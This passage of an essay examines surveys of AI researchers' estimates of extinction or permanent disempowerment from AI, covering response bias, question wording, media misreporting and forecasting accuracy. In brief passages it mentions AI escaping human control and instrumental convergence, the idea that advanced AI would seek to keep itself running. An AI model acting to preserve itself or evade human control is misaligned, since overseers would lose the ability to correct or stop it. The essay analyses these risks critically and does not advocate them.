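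The talk's page mentions only extinction and leaves out permanent disempowerment. The essay includes both outcomes, but in its plane comparison everyone dies. That comparison doesn't fit permanent disempowerment, which could mean that people survive without any control over their future, though that would still be terrible.

The phrase "believes there's a 10% chance" suggests a more settled view than AI Impacts asked for, although it is an ordinary way to describe someone who gives a 10% probability. AI Impacts had told respondents, "Please just give us your current best guesses." Respondents were also guessing about machines that nobody had built, whereas engineers can test a plane they have built.

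The plane comparison was still in use in September 2026, without mention of the survey. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagined Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. This version fits better because those aircraft, like the AI systems in question, don't exist yet. Axios also explained that a 10% estimate inside an AI lab can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty". That is a reason not to treat the number as a measurement, but it doesn't make the risk small, just as few people would board a plane if its engineers could only guess that it was 90% safe.

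The South African column *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (Stuff, 2023) took its figure from the *New York Times* essay. It copied the essay's sentence faithfully, so it also left out the control clause and repeated the figure of 700 people.

IT Brew and IFLScience presented the median of 5% as an average. The mean answer to the five-outcome question that year was 9%. Quoting only the 2022 mean of 14% would mislead in the opposite direction, because at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less.

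IT Brew and Business Insider both played the risk down. IT Brew's "only" is the writer's own judgement of what 5% means. Business Insider made a more serious mistake by presenting 5%, a minimum, as a typical answer. Of the 58% who gave at least 5%, about two-thirds gave at least 10%. Only around a fifth of all respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%. The article's broader statement that most researchers don't think such outcomes very likely is correct.

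The page by If Anyone Builds It reports the 2022 result of 48% accurately and with the right wording, though it counts 179 people who never answered the question. It does not mention that the figure had fallen to 38% in the 2023 survey, which put the same question to almost five times as many people.

### Did only a handful of people answer?

Some readers of the 2022 results objected that the extinction figures came from just 149 and 162 of the 738 respondents. Half of 162 is 81 people, a small base for a claim about a whole profession.

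In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied that the counts are low because each person received only a random selection of the questions. Few people skipped the questions they saw. In 2023, an average of 96% of those shown an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered the one skipped most often. That year, 97% of respondents answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered one of the three extinction versions.

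This dispels the suspicion that most respondents had refused to answer. Random assignment also means that each small group should resemble the respondents as a whole, but estimates from a small group are still imprecise. With 162 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. With the 661 answers of 2023, the margin is about four.

Grace's percentages are also for 2023, and the 2022 survey was weaker. Only 73% of respondents finished it, compared with 95% in 2023. AI Impacts asked only some respondents the extinction questions, and 311 people, or 42% of respondents, answered one. It asked everyone the five-outcome question, but 179 of the 738 didn't answer. If all 179 would have answered below 10%, the share giving at least 10% would drop from 48% to 36%, and the median might fall below 5%. Grace did a similar worst-case calculation for 2023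 and found that the medians would stay at 5%.

The best answer to the objection about small numbers is the 2023 repeat survey, in which four times as many people answered the loss-of-control question and the median was again 10%. The small numbers were a good reason for caution in the spring of 2023, when Harris and Raskin were giving their talk, but they are a much weaker one now. The repeat survey doesn't show whether the people who took it resemble those who ignored the invitation.

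### What respondents had in mind

Other critics objected to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. The five-outcome question did require that assumption, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were the same or higher, so the assumption alone can't explain the 5%.

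Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen, or what the AI would be able to do and when. The loss-of-control version of the question gives a cause, though a broad one. Two people who both answer 5% to one of the other versions may be thinking of quite different events.

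It is also uncertain whether people who write "5%" mean one in twenty. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that someone with a tiny probability in mind would enter 0% or 1%, and that it would be strange if the many answers of 10% and above were also confused attempts at tiny numbers. This is a good reply to the idea that people merely rounded up, but it is less convincing against the possibility that the format shapes the estimate itself. Her surveys asked for this risk only as a percentage.

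Grace concedes that it "can be misleading" to shorten the results to "risk of extinction". Her team added "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" to the question to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive, so nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents wrote in other risks and, in her experience, AI researchers often worry more about other things.

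Other answers in the 2023 survey fit her impression. Respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information such as deepfakes came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. When Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern, a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. The ratings mix how likely a scenario is with how bad it would be, so they are only indirect evidence.

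The journal article presents these results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", so journalists did not invent the shorthand. Because the answers to all four questions were so similar, the article also suggests that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or disempowerment. That is compatible with Grace's concession if most respondents were thinking of disempowerment. The published answers can't show whether they were, since no version of the question asked about extinction alone.

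## Who answered, and what later surveys found, 2024–2026

About 15% of the people Grace's team contacted in 2023 responded. On the five-outcome question, 38% of respondents, or about 6% of everyone contacted, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 6%, if all the nonrespondents would have answered below 10%, to about 91%, if all of them would have answered 10% or more. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how the nonrespondents would have answered.

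Some readers think a 15% response rate is too low under any assumption. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under AI Impacts' announcement of the results, noted that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60% before publishing a survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace replies that 15% is ordinary for a survey like hers. She cites a 2003 analysis by Hamilton of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for mailings to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. This is a fair defence of her team's effort, but it doesn't settle whether the answers are biased, which depends on how much response rates differed between worried and unworried people.

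### How strong the bias would have to be

Another commenter in the same thread put numbers on the worry. Suppose researchers who see at least a 10% risk were three times as likely to respond as those who don't. A reported share of 40% would then correspond to a true share of about 20%. In general, if the reported share is s and worried people are r times as likely to respond, the true share is s / (s + r(1 − s)). Applied to the lowest and highest results of 2023, the formula gives these figures:

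| Worried people's chance of responding, compared with others | True share if 38% reported | True share if 51% reported |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as high | 48% | 61% |
| The same | 38% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as high | 29% | 41% |
| Twice as high | 23% | 34% |
| Three times as high | 17% | 26% |

The commenter thought even a ratio of two was implausible, since demographic groups, such as academics and industry researchers, differed by a factor of about 1.5 at most. If the commenter is right, a substantial minority of the field sees a risk of at least 10%.

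The widely quoted median of 5% is more sensitive to who responded. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If those people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the median for the whole group would be below 5%. For the median to be 10% instead, people who gave less than 10% would have to be about 1.6 times as likely to respond as everyone else.

Self-selection can be far stronger when people know the topic in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard, using a lightly adapted version of Grace's extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard audience also answered more than two years later and chose from ranges instead of typing a number, but neither difference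 seems likely to explain a tenfold gap. So it matters a great deal how much Grace's invitations revealed about the topic.

### What Grace's checks can exclude

The 2023 invitation did not mention risk. According to Grace, only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. That is roughly 500 people, or 3% of those who didn't respond, so nearly all the others never saw a question about extinction. Some may have recognised her name or organisation. In 2022 she tried different combinations of logos, including Oxford's, AI Impacts' and none at all, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Each drew a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders.

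The invitation did reveal that the survey was about the future. Researchers who find long-range speculation pointless could decline for that reason alone, and they may well put the risk lower than their colleagues do. In 2024 Grace gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands she had contacted, twelve gave an explanation. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down.

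Paying people $50 should attract some who have no interest in the topic, so the decision to take part depends less on a person's views. But $50 means more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer, so payment may also skew the sample toward students. When a forum commenter proposed offering $100 to a smaller sample, Grace replied that she had tried it and "if anything it lowered the response rate". She still suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. This would be one of the more informative tests because it could show whether people who need more persuading hold different views.

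The 95% completion rate rules out the idea that unworried people quit halfway through. Grace also infers from it that the subject put few people off at the start, since anyone repelled by questions about extinction should have quit when they reached them. That inference is weaker, because paid respondents who have already answered several pages of questions have a reason to finish, and those with the strongest objections may never have begun.

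Grace and colleagues also looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. They made up about a tenth of the people contacted, so correcting for their lower response rate would move any reported share by less than four percentage points. People who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher median estimates of risk, so including more of them would make the results more alarming. This comparison can't detect whether respondents and non-respondents of the same sex, country and career stage hold different views, as critics suspect.

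Grace's most persuasive check uses a question about how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the answer she would expect from people who work on AI safety. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%, so campaigners who rushed to take part can't have produced the 5% median. The check doesn't rule out a milder bias, since some people who had barely considered the subject may have been more inclined than others to click on a survey about the future.

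If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% may be little more than a first reaction. One forum commenter suspected that many respondents wrote 5% to mean "small chance, don't know". Another, who defended the survey, thought that respondents' lack of reflection was a bigger problem for interpreting it than the response rate, which seems right.

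The same breakdown is relevant to the far smaller extinction risks that people gave Karger and colleagues in the "1 in X" format. Grace argues that if people write 5% only because they have never thought about tiny probabilities, those who have thought longest about advanced AI should give lower numbers. In her surveys they give similar or somewhat higher ones. But worried people are more likely to keep thinking about the subject, so the pattern could arise even if reflection lowered most people's estimates. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, only one experiment has shown the effect, and that nobody knows whether the "1 in X" answers are more reliable. Her team could test for the effect by giving half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" form.

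### Asking researchers what worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) avoided probabilities in *What are AI researchers worried about?* The team, based at University College London, collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a large preprint server since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them in the summer of 2024 without offering payment. The survey population was broader than Grace's because it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

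O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while Grace puts it at 4%. Both are correct, because the 7.6% counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and the 4% counts the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed. In Grace's 2023 survey, 15% of the sample started and 14% reached the last question, so anyone who dismisses her survey because of non-response should be at least as wary of the O'Donovan survey. The team acknowledges that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

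Their central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents wrote 3,718 answers in their own words, and the team sorted these by hand into about 50 categories, placing some answers in two or three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth, with 3.4%.

Two other categories, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), overlap with what Grace asked about. One answer under "disempowerment" predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI grows more capable, which is close to the wording of Grace's question. All three categories together make up at most 8.4%, and less if some answers fell into more than one. That is still small, but more than double the figure in the team's abstract.

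In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a summary hosted by the research programme Responsible AI UK, the team answers, "Our survey suggests not". This overstates the result, because the team had asked for one top worry, and a person can be concerned about several things. Etzioni made a similar mistake in 2016 when he inferred from answers about timing that experts saw no threat.

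If 100 researchers each see a 5% chance that AI will end human control of the future and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with false information, all of them might name misinformation as their top worry. The share naming existential risk would then be 0%, although the median probability is 5%. The two results are compatible because one ranks worries and the other estimates the probability of a single risk. In 2023, Grace's respondents similarly rated false information as the scenario that deserved most concern.

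The combination is still a little strange, because between 38% and 51% of Grace's respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome comparable to extinction, and someone who really believed that would have good reason to mention it first. Some may care more about harms that are already happening or that they can do something about. Others may not take their own estimate very seriously, which would fit the evidence that many had hardly thought about it.

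O'Donovan and colleagues object that Grace's questions treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide the diversity of their views. The first objection has some merit, but the second is less fair, because Grace's team publishes the full spread of answers and it is mostly journalists who reduce it to a median. Open-ended questions have a drawback too, since the results depend on how the survey team categorizes the answers.

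Where the two surveys overlap, their results are closer than readers might expect from the argument between their organisers. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Most of Grace's respondents also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. O'Donovan and colleagues describe Bao and colleagues' survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

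### Disagreement about general intelligence

In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, a term the team left undefined, is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest chose neither. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), but were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Tech Brew (2025) reported that they saw more benefits than risks overall.

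The AAAI, whose fellows Etzioni had polled, ran a survey with 475 respondents. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of them thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the Grace forecasts, although people sometimes contrast the two, because it concerns a method rather than a date. A researcher could doubt that larger versions of existing systems would be enough and still expect someone to find the missing ideas within twenty years. When asked about priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly.

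A much smaller survey, of 111 AI experts, explored why researchers disagree about catastrophic risks. Although 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about these risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence". This is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running. The least concerned participants were also the least familiar with such concepts. They may be unconcerned because they don't know the arguments, or they may never have read the arguments because the subject seemed far-fetched. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and 111 people are too few to represent the field.

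### A panel that answers repeatedly

Grace's team draws a new sample for each survey, while the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also surveys "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey round from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

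For this wave, the institute defined artificial general intelligence as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. They then gave the year they expected this agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert's answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

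The 2050 date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability of 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), which puts the 50% date in the late 2050s. Reporting that experts expect general intelligence by 2050 would be the same kind of error as dropping the "never" answers from Müller and Bostrom's poll.

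The panel's date is also later than the 2047 that Grace's team obtained for HLMI in 2023. Yet the panel's target looks easier, since it excludes physical work and lets machines cost more than people. Economists and policy researchers may be more cautious than machine-learning authors. Panelists also had to forecast both the technology and their colleagues' agreement, which could come later.

Questions about what other panelists will say are easy to misreport. In an earlier wave, the average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would judge a "rapid" scenario to be the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under its launch post. The two statements differ because a panelist certain that progress would be moderate might still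 expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid.

### Whether AI researchers can forecast AI

The panel offers some evidence on a deeper objection, that expertise in building AI does not make someone an expert in predicting it. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that shape progress. Surveying AI researchers also tilts the sample towards optimists about the field, because people who think AI has little future seldom make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists this bias among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

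In tests of short-range forecasts since 2025, experts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, as Grace's respondents did for mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though only on problems from one calendar quarter, and the set keeps changing.

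Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when panelists forecast a measure kept by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It tracks the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The figure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters, who had a proven record in other subjects, gave almost the same forecast as the experts, 3.5 hours. The two groups also gave similar dates for general intelligence, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

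These misses concern benchmarks a few months or years ahead. They are weak evidence that the long-range dates are too late, since progress on programming tests may not carry over to every occupation. They are even weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody can build a track record of forecasting it.

Grace largely concedes the point about skill. In the AI Impacts FAQ she writes that respondents disagree so widely that, on average, each must be fairly inaccurate, and that readers should treat the results as rough estimates. One of her two reasons for asking anyway is that any policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. This is plausible for questions close to researchers' daily work, but harder to assess for the fate of humanity, which depends as much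 on governments and companies as on algorithms.

Her other reason is that the surveys refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. This argument doesn't require researchers to be good forecasters, and it holds even if none of the researchers who didn't respond were worried. In 2023, more than a thousand published AI authors, 38% of respondents, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

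In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow that development deliberately. Like Grace's thousand authors, the signatures show a minimum number of worried insiders, but not how many of their colleagues disagree.
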